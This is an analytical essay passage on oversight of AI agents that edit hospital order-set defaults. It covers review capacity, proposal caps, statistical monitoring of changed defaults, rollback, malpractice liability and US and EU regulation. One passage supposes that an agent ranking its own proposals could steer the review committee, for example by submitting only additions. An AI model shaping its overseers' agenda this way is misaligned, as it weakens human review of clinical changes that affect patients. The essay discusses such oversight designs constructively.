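Suggestions that seem useful on a first reading still need a proper review. If 19% were useful, as in the study, that would be about 2,800 of the 15,000. At half an hour each, they would take one person another 1,400 hours, and a committee several times that. Joyce and colleagues describe how Bryan Health assesses new AI tools through five working groups, each with 12 questions. Sixty questions seem reasonable for a new tool, but asking them about all 15,000 suggestions would require 900,000 answers. This is presumably why Bryan Health first decides which proposals need the full assessment.

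Under the older procedures, the request form did some of this filtering without anyone intending it. A doctor who wanted an alert had to care enough to fill in the form and defend the alert before a committee. An agent can make requests without that effort, so the hospital has to limit them deliberately.

At the rates in the study, using Vanderbilt's own filter on all the order sets would save about 220 hours of reading but discard about 230 useful suggestions, or roughly one for every hour saved. That loss might be acceptable when the suggestion is to add a second painkiller, but not when it corrects a dose.

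Batching saves more time when many edits share one reason. If a manufacturer withdraws a drug that appears in 60 order sets, a committee can decide once and let software apply the result. Liu and colleagues propose another form of batching, in which the system runs periodically and an expert sends each suggestion to the relevant specialists, who review it when they have time. But if a committee has to accept or reject a batch as a whole, it may approve one bad edit along with 59 sensible ones, so reviewers must be able to remove single edits without sending back the rest.

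Sampling works for harmless, uniform edits such as spelling corrections. If reviewers check 59 edits at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the batch are faulty. But in a batch of 1,000, that could still mean almost 50 faulty edits. And if only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including it. A hospital should therefore check every edit that has high reach or could cause serious harm, and sample only from the rest.

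A limit on the number of proposals is a blunt remedy but probably the most useful one. If a committee can properly review 20 edits a month, the agent should submit no more than 20. The agent would then have to choose which edits to submit. Vanderbilt's model rated usefulness poorly on its own, so the hospital should rank proposals by their reach and potential harm, not by the agent's own ratings. A limit also spaces out changes, which makes it easier to tell which one altered the orders.

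Whoever ranks the proposals gains some power over the committee, much like the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model. For example, an agent could fill all 20 places on the list with additions and never propose removing anything. Reviewers should occasionally read the proposals that ranked too low to make the list.

### Is slow review worse than none?

While an edit waits for careful review, the old default stays in force, and committees rarely see the harm this can cause. If a better default would spare 50 patients a month an unnecessary test, a six-month wait means 300 unnecessary tests. Those patients deserve as much protection as the ones a bad edit would harm. An outdated default also never had to pass the eight checks above, so it is odd to treat it as the safe choice.

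This objection is a strong reason not to review every edit slowly, but only a weak reason to skip review of important ones. If Vanderbilt had run its system on every order set and applied the results, it would have made about 12,000 edits that its physicians saw little point in. Current models would probably do much better. If nine in ten suggestions were good, waiting would delay more good edits and stop fewer bad ones, and a hospital could reasonably let low-risk edits through after automatic tests and a quick look by one person. It should still fully review edits to widely used forms, because one mistake there affects everyone who uses the form.

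Delays also matter more for widely used forms. An edit to a form that clinicians use 1,000 times a month should get the earliest and most thorough review. If reviewers take edits in order of arrival, an urgent correction can wait behind a month of minor additions.

In an emergency, such as a default dose that is ten times too high, the senior approvers that ONC recommends could approve a fix the same day. Their approval could expire after two weeks unless the committee confirms it. If it expires, the software should escalate the matter and must not restore the dangerous dose. An agent should be able to flag an emergency but not declare one, or same-day approval will soon become routine.

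AI could also shorten the backlog of routine reviews. Checking each of Vanderbilt's 1,496 order sets once a year means reviewing about six every working day, and an agent could point out which ones conflict with new guidelines. But it could not yet certify that the rest are sound, because Liu and colleagues did not systematically measure how many faults their system missed in ordinary order sets. An order set with no suggestions might be up to date or might contain an error the system missed.

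## How can the effects of a changed default be tracked and undone?

A good change review ends with a prediction, such as a rise of 40 to 60 percentage points in telemetry orders, and someone has to check it after release. A hospital can estimate what clinicians would have ordered under the old default by looking at past orders, observing clinicians who still have the old version, or switching back and seeing what they order.

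### How many orders it takes

Suppose clinicians order a test on 20% of forms, and an edit raises the share to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% two-sided threshold, the hospital needs about

7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

forms under each version. The sum in brackets measures random variation, and the 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance. If the edit raises the share only to 21%, the hospital needs about 25,600 forms under each version. A form that clinicians use 1,000 times a month would supply the first number in about five weeks and the second in just over two years.

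### Charting the order rate

The easiest method is to count orders before and after the default changes. It treats every patient alike, so it raises few ethical questions, but the result also reflects anything else that changed at the same time. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) lists several such problems, including other programs that start in the same period and the tendency of an unusually bad month to be followed by a more ordinary one.

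A control chart improves on a simple count by showing how much the rate normally varies. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains how hospitals could use these charts, which come from manufacturing, to monitor AI systems. Staff plot the rate each month between two limits and investigate when a point falls outside them. With 1,000 forms a month and a usual rate of 20%, chance produces a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so limits set three standard deviations from the usual rate are 16.2% and 23.8%. A jump to 25% has about an 80% chance of crossing the upper limit in the first month, but a rise to 21% would take more than five years, on average, to cross it.

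A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the excess from month to month. If *x* is this month's rate, *μ* the usual rate and *K* an allowance for noise, then

new total = max(0, old total + *x* − *μ* − *K*),

and staff get an alert when the total passes a threshold. Walker, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data*, applied this method to 7,578 English general practices. They set *K* at half a standard deviation and the threshold at five. With those settings, the chart would detect the rise from 20% to 21% after about 15 months on average.

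Walker and colleagues chart each practice's rank among its peers instead of its raw prescribing rate, so a national trend or a winter peak doesn't trigger alerts for every practice. This would be a weakness if one vendor's AI system changed the same default in every practice, because prescribing would shift without changing any practice's rank.

Control charts help little when a form has no history or when a hospital makes several edits in the same month. They also produce false alarms. If Vanderbilt kept an ordinary control chart for each of its 1,496 order sets, chance alone would set off about four alarms a month.

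### Running two versions at once

A staged release gives the new version to a few clinics first. If the edit put an obviously wrong dose on every form, those clinics would probably notice quickly, before the error reached patients elsewhere. But a first stage with 50 forms a month would take almost two years to collect the 1,090 needed to detect a five-point rise. The first clinics are also often volunteers, which may not use the form as others do. Choosing them at random avoids that problem, as in the palliative care trial that switched 11 hospitals in random order.

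NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has made random assignment part of its routine work. Horwitz and colleagues describe ten randomized projects in the program's first year, run by a team that cost less than $350,000 a year. NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* now lists 47 completed trials, mostly of alerts, reminders and phone calls. Some showed that established programs had no effect; calling patients after they left the hospital, for example, did not reduce readmissions. Another project showed that a flu vaccination alert was appearing in the operating room.

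The program also shows how a randomized test can mislead. Horwitz and colleagues reported that an alert about helping patients quit smoking worked best when it mentioned that doctors could bill for the counseling. They projected 1,842 more patients a year with prescriptions and $373,000 in billings. In *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (2021), Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues later analyzed what appears to be the same experiment. Before the experiment began, clinics that would receive the billing message were already acting on 26% of these alerts, compared with 21% in the other two groups. After they adjusted for this difference, no message did clearly better than another. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first was about prescriptions and the second was about any response to the alert. The team now checks clinics' past response rates before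 assigning them to groups.

A trial at UCLA Health tested something closer to a default. The software detected when a doctor was about to repeat an HbA1c test, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, within 30 days of the last one. For a random half of patients, it showed the previous result, advised against repeating the test and removed the order unless the doctor chose to keep it. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, report that doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients in this group (10%) and 104 orders for the 161 other patients (65%).

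The software reduced testing by about 55 percentage points. Doctors in the group that got no prompt still left about a third of the orders unsigned, so without that group for comparison, UCLA might have credited the software with preventing 90% of the tests. The trial can't separate the effect of removing the order from the effect of the advice. Installing the randomization software and setting up the trial took about 340 staff hours. Later trials should take less time, and Epic now has a simpler randomization feature built in.

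Randomizing patients works badly when the same clinician often sees both versions. This was uncommon at UCLA, where only 25 of 249 clinicians had patients in both groups, but in NYU's flu alert trial nearly every nurse saw both alerts, which may have hidden a real difference. Randomizing whole clinics prevents this but requires more order forms, because doctors in one clinic tend to order alike. With 100 forms per clinic and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the variance and the number of forms needed both grow by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. Detecting the five-point rise would then take about 6,500 forms from 65 clinics for each version, or 130 clinics in total, which few hospitals have.

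Neither the patients nor the doctors at UCLA knew about the trial, and the university's ethics board ruled that it was not research on human subjects. That seems reasonable for a repeat blood test. Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions*, accept trials without individual consent when the risk is minimal and asking is impracticable. They are more doubtful when a change departs from standard care, overrides the clinician's judgment or depends on how a patient weighs the trade-offs. A default that makes do-not-resuscitate orders more likely fits the last description. When a trial needs consent, the record system can help obtain it. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a London hospital trial of fluid restriction that handled consent through the record and routine care.

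Pletcher and colleagues recommend that an ethics board review even trials that might count as quality improvement. NYU's team, by contrast, typically certifies its own alert tests as quality improvement. Outside review seems better when an AI system proposes the edits, because the system could suggest experiments faster than the people running them could consider the risks.

A trial is also hard to justify when one version is clearly better. After NYU's flu alert trial found no benefit from new wording, the team removed the "dismiss" button, so that a nurse who hurriedly accepted the alert would order the vaccine. The team gave this version to everyone, and alerts per patient fell by 64%. Vaccination compliance was 87.7%, down from about 91% during the trial. The two periods covered different parts of the flu season, so nobody can tell whether removing the button caused the drop in compliance.

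### Keeping a group on the old version

When a trial ends, the hospital usually gives everyone the better version, so it no longer has a comparison group. It could instead keep a small group, called a holdout, on the old version. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for scores that predict a patient's risk of illness. Doctors treat the patients a score marks as high-risk, so fewer of them fall ill. A new score based on those patients would underestimate the risk. An AI agent that learned from orders placed under its own default would make a similar mistake, as in the telemetry example.

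Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a useful score from some patients, which can seem unethical, confines the harm to a few people, while an inaccurate score harms everyone who depends on it. The holdout group must be large enough to give a good estimate without depriving too many people of the score. Under their assumptions, the total harm with a well-chosen holdout size grows as *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients means only four times the harm. This favors sharing one holdout across a hospital network.

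The argument for a holdout, a group of clinics that keeps the old default for comparison, is weaker once a trial has shown that the old default is worse. No patient should get a dose known to be wrong just to allow a comparison. A holdout suits cases where both versions are acceptable, such as a default of 10 or 12 tablets. The hospital can rotate which clinics are in it.

Reversing a changed default can help measure its effect without a holdout group. It can largely rule out a general trend as the cause, as it did for the platelet counts at Hershey. But reversal can miss an effect if clinicians have formed a habit, and it is wrong to withdraw a default that is preventing harm just to measure its effect.

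The table compares detection times for a form with 1,000 uses a month and a usual order rate of 20%.

| Method | Rise to 25% | Rise to 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control chart | About 1 month | More than 5 years |
| CUSUM | About 2 months | About 15 months |
| Before-and-after test | 5 weeks on each side | 2 years on each side |
| Random split, half on each version | About 2 months | More than 4 years |
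| Holdout of 10% | About 6 months | Almost 12 years |

The chart figures are average times to an alarm, while the others are the times needed for an 80% chance of detection. The charts look fast partly because they assume the usual rate is known and nothing else is changing. The random split and the holdout take longer but don't depend on that assumption.

### Ten edits of one point each

A one-point rise may not be worth years of study, but an AI agent can make many small edits. Suppose it makes ten, about a month apart, and each raises the order rate by one point. If staff test each version against the one before it, using 1,090 forms per version, they have roughly an 8% chance of detecting any particular rise. There is about a 40% chance that they detect none of them as the rate goes from 20% to 30%. If they catch one edit and reverse it, the rate falls by only one point.

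If staff compare the tenth version with the original, they are almost certain to detect the difference with the same number of forms. A CUSUM chart that keeps 20% as its usual rate would typically raise an alarm around the fourth edit. If staff reset the usual rate after every edit, the chart would probably never raise an alarm. Walker and colleagues reset the usual rate to that of the preceding 12 months after an alarm, which suits a service meant to report recent changes but would hide this kind of drift. *Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing* instead uses a fixed baseline year, 2016, to track opioid alerts.

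Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. Each new drug is slightly worse than the last, so the standard slowly falls. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for updates to diagnostic software. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure of accuracy by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was close enough to its predecessor to be acceptable, but after two updates both measures were worse than at the start. Accuracy declined steadily under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version.

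When updates were compared only with the first version, software that had improved could lose all of the improvement and still pass. Similarly, if good edits cut unnecessary tests from 20% of forms to 10% and later edits brought them back to 20%, a comparison with the original would find no change. The policies that controlled the decline tested each update against every version approved so far, but they were slower to accept real improvements when those came quickly.

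A fixed baseline also becomes outdated as patients and guidelines change. After five years, new evidence might justify a rise from 20% to 30%. A holdout helps because it shows what the original default would produce with today's patients.

### What to count besides orders

The share of clinicians who change a default is easy to log and can give an early warning. If many clinicians replace a default of 20 with 12, the default probably should be 12. A low share is as hard to interpret as a low editing rate for AI drafts. Staff should also record the values clinicians type, since the average alone would not have shown the shift in the Penn emergency departments.

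Differences between patient groups take longer to detect. If one patient in ten has kidney disease, a form used 1,000 times a month yields only 100 such cases, and detecting a five-point rise among them takes about 11 months of data from before the edit and 11 from after. Changes in serious outcomes take even longer to detect. If a complication affects 1% of patients, detecting a rise to 1.5% requires about 7,700 patients under each version, more than the San Francisco painkiller trial had. A hospital would do better to count orders for patients with a recorded reason to avoid the drug than to wait until enough of them have been harmed for the change to be detectable.

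Pletcher and colleagues also recommend measuring unintended effects, including staff workload and costs. For a palliative care default, that would mean checking whether the extra referrals delayed consultations that doctors had requested.

New staff need separate attention because they never saw the old default. An experienced doctor may remember why the default used to be 12, while a new resident may learn 20 as normal practice. A hospital could give some new residents a blank field and compare their prescriptions with those of colleagues who see the default. If it later blanked the field for everyone, it could check whether the residents who trained with the default still entered 20.

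### Screening the whole system

All of these measurements start from a known edit, but a form can also go wrong when nobody has touched it. The Mayo Clinic searched for such cases among about 1,500 interruptive alerts, which stop clinicians until they respond. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) ranked the alerts by how often hospital staff overrode them in the first half of 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides were steady for eight of them and had risen sharply for three.

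A panel of more than 30 experts reviewed the worst alerts, and the team investigated one of the rising three in depth. This alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. The team found no fault in its logic and no recent edit. Overrides had jumped around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who didn't consider the task theirs. The team recommended showing it silently to infection control staff instead, but reports no figures on the results.

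The search took little work because it used reporting tools that Mayo already had. But ranking alerts by overrides finds the ones that annoy people, and an alert that had stopped appearing would rank at the bottom. A similar search for bad defaults should cover both the fields that clinicians nearly always change and the fields that they almost never change even though their patients differ widely.

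### Rolling back

To undo an edit, the hospital needs a stored copy of the old version, including the lists and drug codes it relied on. Otherwise a restored alert might look for a code that no longer exists, as the amiodarone alert did. Reversing the third of ten edits while keeping the other nine creates a combination nobody has used before, so staff should test it before using it.

Before anyone has a reason to defend the edit, the hospital should also decide what will trigger a rollback. Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds before an AI tool goes into use. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* suggests at least two or three conditions that automatically prompt a review. For a preselected painkiller, these could be orders above the predicted range for two months, any clear rise in orders for patients with kidney disease, and a single report of serious harm linked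 to the default. The San Francisco case would probably have met the second condition.

Restoring the old default is not always safe. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute way of working for when a tool goes offline. For a default, the substitute could be an empty field that the doctor must fill in, which is slower but doesn't bring back an outdated dose.

Restoring the old default changes only future forms. If a bad edit to a hospital's order form adds 100 orders a month and staff take three months to notice, about 300 extra orders will already exist. Clinicians can review and cancel those that are still open, such as repeat prescriptions and scheduled tests. To find them, the hospital must record which version of the form each order came from and whether the clinician changed the default. Some effects can't be undone, such as a patient having already taken a drug. Do-not-resuscitate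 orders shouldn't be cancelled in bulk, because each one calls for another conversation with the patient.

The bad number may also remain in doctors' saved favorites and in the earlier orders that AI tools such as Oracle's draw on, so staff should check both places.

Habits are the hardest part to reverse, and may be why surgical residents in Memphis kept writing 20 after the default disappeared. The Michigan surgeons never noticed that their default had changed, so a silent correction is unlikely to make anyone reconsider a number they have learned. The hospital should therefore tell clinicians what was wrong with the default and keep counting their orders after removing it.

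## Who answers for harm from a default that an AI wrote?

Rolling back a bad default protects future patients, but it doesn't help anyone the default has already harmed. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its order sets. The hospital's EHR vendor built the agent on an AI developer's model. The agent proposes preselecting ibuprofen in the order set for pain on admission, and a committee approves the change. A month later, a resident signs the order set for a patient whose chart lists kidney disease. The patient takes ibuprofen for four days and develops kidney failure.

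The case is invented but plausible. When San Francisco hospitals preselected a drug of this type, orders also rose for patients with a recorded reason to avoid it, although kidney injuries did not clearly increase. The patient in the invented case could seek compensation from the resident, the hospital, the record vendor or the AI developer.

### The clinician who signed

Most malpractice claims allege negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted with less than reasonable care and so caused the injury. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) applies Australian law to a hypothetical case of faulty clinical decision support. A hospital's software recommends a beta blocker for a patient being discharged after a heart attack. The patient already takes a drug with the same effect, but the software's drug database lists it in a separate group. The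 clinician follows the recommendation, and the patient dies of an overdose three days later.

Prictor expects the patient's family to win against the clinician. A court would weigh the chance that the software was wrong against the effort of checking the medication record. The clinician could call colleagues to testify that relying on the software was accepted practice, but few respected doctors would defend relying on it completely. The resident who signed for ibuprofen is in much the same position, because the kidney disease was in the chart and checking would have taken seconds.

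The result changes if the AI agent instead raised a default from 12 opioid tablets to 14, and the extra two harmed a patient. Other doctors could honestly testify that they would also have prescribed 14, partly because they see the same default. Courts judge doctors largely by what competent colleagues do, and a default used by all of a vendor's customers influences what those colleagues do. A bad default can therefore lower the standard that courts apply to the doctors who accept it.

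### The hospital that approved the edit

Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence, so the hospital may well pay for the resident's mistake. A claim about the hospital's own conduct would address the fault more directly. Prictor doesn't discuss hospitals, but American courts have long allowed such claims. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital owes its patients adequate rules and policies for their care. An order set is more like a policy than a single order. Medicare's rules require the hospital's own staff to approve its order sets, so the committee can hardly blame the AI for an edit it accepted.

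The patient's lawyer would argue that the committee should have asked about kidney disease, and that safer designs were available. *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* (2013) describes La Rabida, a children's hospital in Chicago, where no order set had medications completely filled in. Clinicians had to tick each drug and usually edit the details. The patient's hospital could reply that unticked boxes also carry risks, since busy doctors may forget a drug that most patients need.

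Tracking a default's effects could help or hurt the hospital in court. A chart showing a rise in ibuprofen orders among kidney patients would support the hospital's defense if staff had acted on the rise, but would be strong evidence against the hospital if they had seen it and done nothing. A hospital that never tracked the orders would have no such chart to hand over. Unless courts treat a failure to track as careless, fear of lawsuits could discourage the tracking that finds bad defaults.

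US law reduces this fear somewhat. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain material that hospitals prepare for patient safety organizations out of most lawsuits. This encourages candor but makes it harder for an injured patient to learn that the hospital knew about a problem.

### The vendor and the AI developer

A patient who sues a software company for negligence must first show that the company owed them a duty of care. When Prictor wrote, no reported Australian case appeared to address whether software developers owed such a duty even to their users. The harm is serious and foreseeable, which favors the patient. But the patient relied on the clinician, and the company could not control what the clinician did. Prictor thinks the claim would probably fail, though it would be stronger if the software forced clinicians to follow its advice. Defaults are easy to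 change, which helps the company in court even though people often leave them unchanged.

The law makes other allowances when a professional stands between a product and a patient. Under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug company can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Prictor discusses a related defense from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The bottle was opaque, so nobody could have found the snail before the customer drank. A manufacturer may escape liability if it reasonably expected someone to inspect the product before it reached the consumer, and reasonably expected that inspection to be an adequate safeguard, but an opportunity to inspect is not enough.

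The resident could see both the ibuprofen tick and the kidney disease, so that error is like the snail in a clear bottle. The shift from 12 tablets to 14 is like the snail in the opaque bottle, because nothing on one patient's form looks wrong. A vendor would also struggle to claim that it expected a signature to be an adequate safeguard, because the physicians in Biro's simulation missed so many faulty drafts. Its stronger argument is that the hospital's committee had the chance to compare the old and new versions.

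Prictor advises developers to warn clinicians against relying solely on the software. Such a warning would strengthen the developer's defense. Adding it in small print to every order set would cost the vendor almost nothing, but would probably help the vendor's legal position more than it would improve prescribing.

Product liability does not depend on whether anyone was careless. Under Australian consumer law, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by goods that are less safe than the public is entitled to expect, even if someone else bought them. Prictor considers this the patient's clearest way to claim against the developer, but it covers only goods. In *Goldiwood v ADL*, a 2014 dispute over non-medical software, the adjudicator classed software and its regular new releases as goods, but fixes for an individual customer as services. An agent's edit to one hospital's order set looks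 more like a service. The agent itself may be a product, but the hospital can also be called the maker of the order set because its committee approved the contents.

The European Union is making such claims easier. From December 9, 2026, its member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive that counts software, including AI, as a product. When technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove, courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date. A vendor could still argue that its software worked properly and that the hospital configured it badly.

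The AI developer is further from the patient and may not have known that anyone would use its model to edit order sets. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents widen the gaps in information between the company that makes a model, the company that builds a system on it and the organization that uses the system. They call the resulting split in responsibility a "many-hands problem". In the ibuprofen case, the developer knows how it trained the model, the vendor knows what instructions the agent received, and the hospital knows which patients its doctors treat with the order set. A good provenance record would put some of this information in one place.

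Companies can divide the cost of a claim among themselves by contract, but a patient who isn't a party to the contract generally can't sue under it. The Practice Fusion settlement resolved government claims about kickbacks and certification, so it doesn't establish who must compensate patients.

### Would the doctor have ordered it anyway?

A patient must normally show that the fault more likely than not caused the injury. A claim against the resident is relatively simple, since the resident signed the order and the patient took the drug. In a claim about the default, the patient must also show that the resident probably wouldn't have ordered ibuprofen if the box hadn't been pre-ticked.

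In the San Francisco trial, the share of patients with a reason to avoid the drug who had an order for it rose from about 18% to about 25%. Assuming the new default prevented no orders, about 18 of every 25 such patients with an order under it would have had one anyway. The default accounts for the other 7, or 28%. On these figures alone, a court would conclude that any particular patient's order was probably not due to the default.

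If *p*₀ is the share of patients with an order under the old default and *p*₁ the share under the new one, the new default accounts for

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

of the orders. This is more than half only if the edit more than doubles the order rate. The platelet count at Hershey would pass easily, since it rose from 7% to 59.4% of transfusion orders, and the default accounts for 88% of the orders placed under it.

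Suppose clinicians use the ibuprofen order set 1,000 times a month and one patient in ten has a reason to avoid the drug. At the San Francisco rates, the tick would add about 84 orders a year for these patients. The hospital could eventually estimate the total with confidence, but no patient could show that the tick caused their own order. The resident's memory may not help, since several of the Michigan surgeons wrongly believed that a new default hadn't affected their prescribing.

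Some American states let patients recover part of their damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, typically after a missed diagnosis. Applying this approach to defaults would give the patient 28% of the damages. It would be fairer than awarding all or nothing, but courts would have to accept statistics from other patients, and often from other hospitals.

Prictor is also pessimistic about proving causation when software works as designed but its interface leads a clinician to make a mistake, for instance through auto-complete or a fixed list of options. A harmful default involves this kind of mistake, and its content is also wrong.

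### Which rules reach the AI editor?

If lawsuits rarely reach the people who set a default, regulation matters more. The table shows which rules would cover an AI system that edits a template or order set but never advises a clinician or patient directly.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover the AI editor? |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on decision support | Reissued January 29, 2026; not binding | Probably not |
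| US certification rule on predictive tools | In force until December 28, 2026 | Only if the EHR vendor supplies the tool, and even then doubtful |
| Medicare rule on approving order sets | In force | Covers the finished order set, whoever wrote it |
| US nondiscrimination rule for health care | In force | Covers the finished order set, but only for discrimination |
| EU AI Act's article on human oversight | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the AI counts as high-risk |

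In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from the rules for medical devices, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that software must meet to qualify. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

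To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, data and testing in plain language, and show what patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. FDA connects this to automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure, and cites a 2004 conference paper on time-critical systems. The experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that time pressure is only part of the problem.

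FDA's list of exempt software includes "evidence-based clinician order sets" for a professional to choose from, provided they also allow independent review. A field prefilled with 20 and no explanation doesn't seem to allow it. Read literally, the condition would deny the exemption to many ordinary order sets, which FDA probably doesn't intend. The condition also concerns only what the software is meant to do, so a developer could probably satisfy it by linking to a guideline, even if doctors never open it.

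Preselection also blurs the line between a list of options and a single answer. An order set with one drug ticked lists several options, but many doctors will treat it as a recommendation of one. FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave "a single, specific, selected output" as a device, but FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that this wording is gone. FDA now says it will not enforce its device requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

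The AI editor fits poorly into this scheme. It sends its proposals to a committee and makes no recommendations for individual patients. FDA's example covers the finished order set without distinguishing between human and AI authors. So the agency would probably review neither the editor nor its edits.

Federal certification of EHR software has required more disclosure, but that requirement is ending. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to provide 31 facts about the tool. These include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it works, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from the commentary site Nonalgorithmic. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes this requirement on December 28, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC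 had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. It cut 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but still chose to drop the AI disclosures.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the disclosures were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That objection is convincing for defaults, because a committee reviewing an AI-made edit has time and reason to ask who paid for the tool.

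The requirement would have helped only partly with defaults. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the definition of a predictive tool covers models that learn from training data and support decisions. An agent that drafts order sets might qualify, but the finished order set is a fixed list that predicts nothing. The duty also applies only to tools the developer supplies as part of its certified product, according to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, so a hospital that builds its own agent or buys one from another company gets no disclosures under this rule.

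Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. Written requirements can also help in a later dispute. In the *Goldiwood* case, the adjudicator found the software acceptable in general but unfit for its purpose, because it lacked functions the buyer had said it needed. A large hospital system can probably insist on these contract terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

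The nondiscrimination rule is broader in one respect because it covers both automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions. It therefore applies to an order set whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a default that gives every patient too many tablets would usually comply.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively during use, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

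Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if certain product safety laws cover it or if it is meant for one of the uses the Act lists. An agent that edits order sets would most likely qualify under the product safety laws, if regulators considered it a medical device. Even then, the person overseeing the AI would be whoever reviews its edits. A doctor who fills in an order set months later isn't using the AI itself, and might get no warning about automation bias.

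After December 28, none of the American rules in the table will require a vendor to explain how its agent arrived at an edit, or a hospital to count orders afterwards.

### Should clinicians or institutions carry the risk?

One reason to hold clinicians responsible is what they know about the patient. The resident had the chart and was the last person who could easily have stopped the ibuprofen. Holding the signer responsible also gives the patient an identifiable person to sue. Prictor adds that if software developers took over part of the duty of care for some decisions, doctors might owe their patients less care in those decisions. A doctor who bore no risk would also have less reason to read the form.

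The case for holding institutions responsible rests partly on the time they can save. If checking the ibuprofen tick took 30 seconds, doctors who used the form 12,000 times a year would spend 100 hours on it. A committee of eight could discuss the default for half an hour, using four hours of staff time in total. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should often fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, and for a bad default that is rarely the doctor. Only the hospital and the vendor can see the pattern across patients, and they can correct the default for everyone at once. Prictor concludes that Australian law still puts most of the risk on clinicians, but questions whether this is fair to people who are encouraged to rely on software and warned not to trust it.

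Institutional liability could also have bad effects. To avoid being sued, a hospital might stop preselecting useful drugs, or refuse to update an old default because a recent edit is easier to blame than years of neglect. Vendors might add more warnings or stop offering agents that edit order sets. These risks are a reason to judge hospitals by how carefully they review and monitor their defaults, rather than make them pay for every bad result.

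When the patient's chart shows that an order is wrong, the clinician can fairly bear part of the responsibility. When the problem shows only in totals across many orders, as with a default of 14 tablets instead of 12, punishing the clinician who signed won't prevent the next case. The hospital should answer for approving that default and failing to monitor it, and the vendor for whatever it knew and didn't disclose, such as the agent's instructions or failures.

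But few patients harmed by a small shift could prove their cases, so lawsuits alone won't enforce this division. Inspectors or insurers could do more by asking hospitals for their order counts, though they would also need information from vendors. Australia exempts much decision support from registration but still requires developers to meet a set of safety principles. Prictor proposes that developers publish their documentation of how they meet these principles, or at least give it to prospective buyers.

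A hospital could also act on its own by promising to cover any clinician who accepts an approved default, unless the patient's chart contains a reason not to. The promise would cover a surgeon who signed for 14 tablets but not the resident who gave ibuprofen to a kidney patient. The committee would then have a financial reason to check whether 14 was the right number.

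## How much authority over defaults should AI agents have?

A hospital that is accountable for its defaults may still want an AI agent to do most of the work on them. It could let the agent release its own edits, only propose edits, or release some kinds of edits but only propose others. The hospital could also keep fewer defaults, which would leave the agent less to decide.

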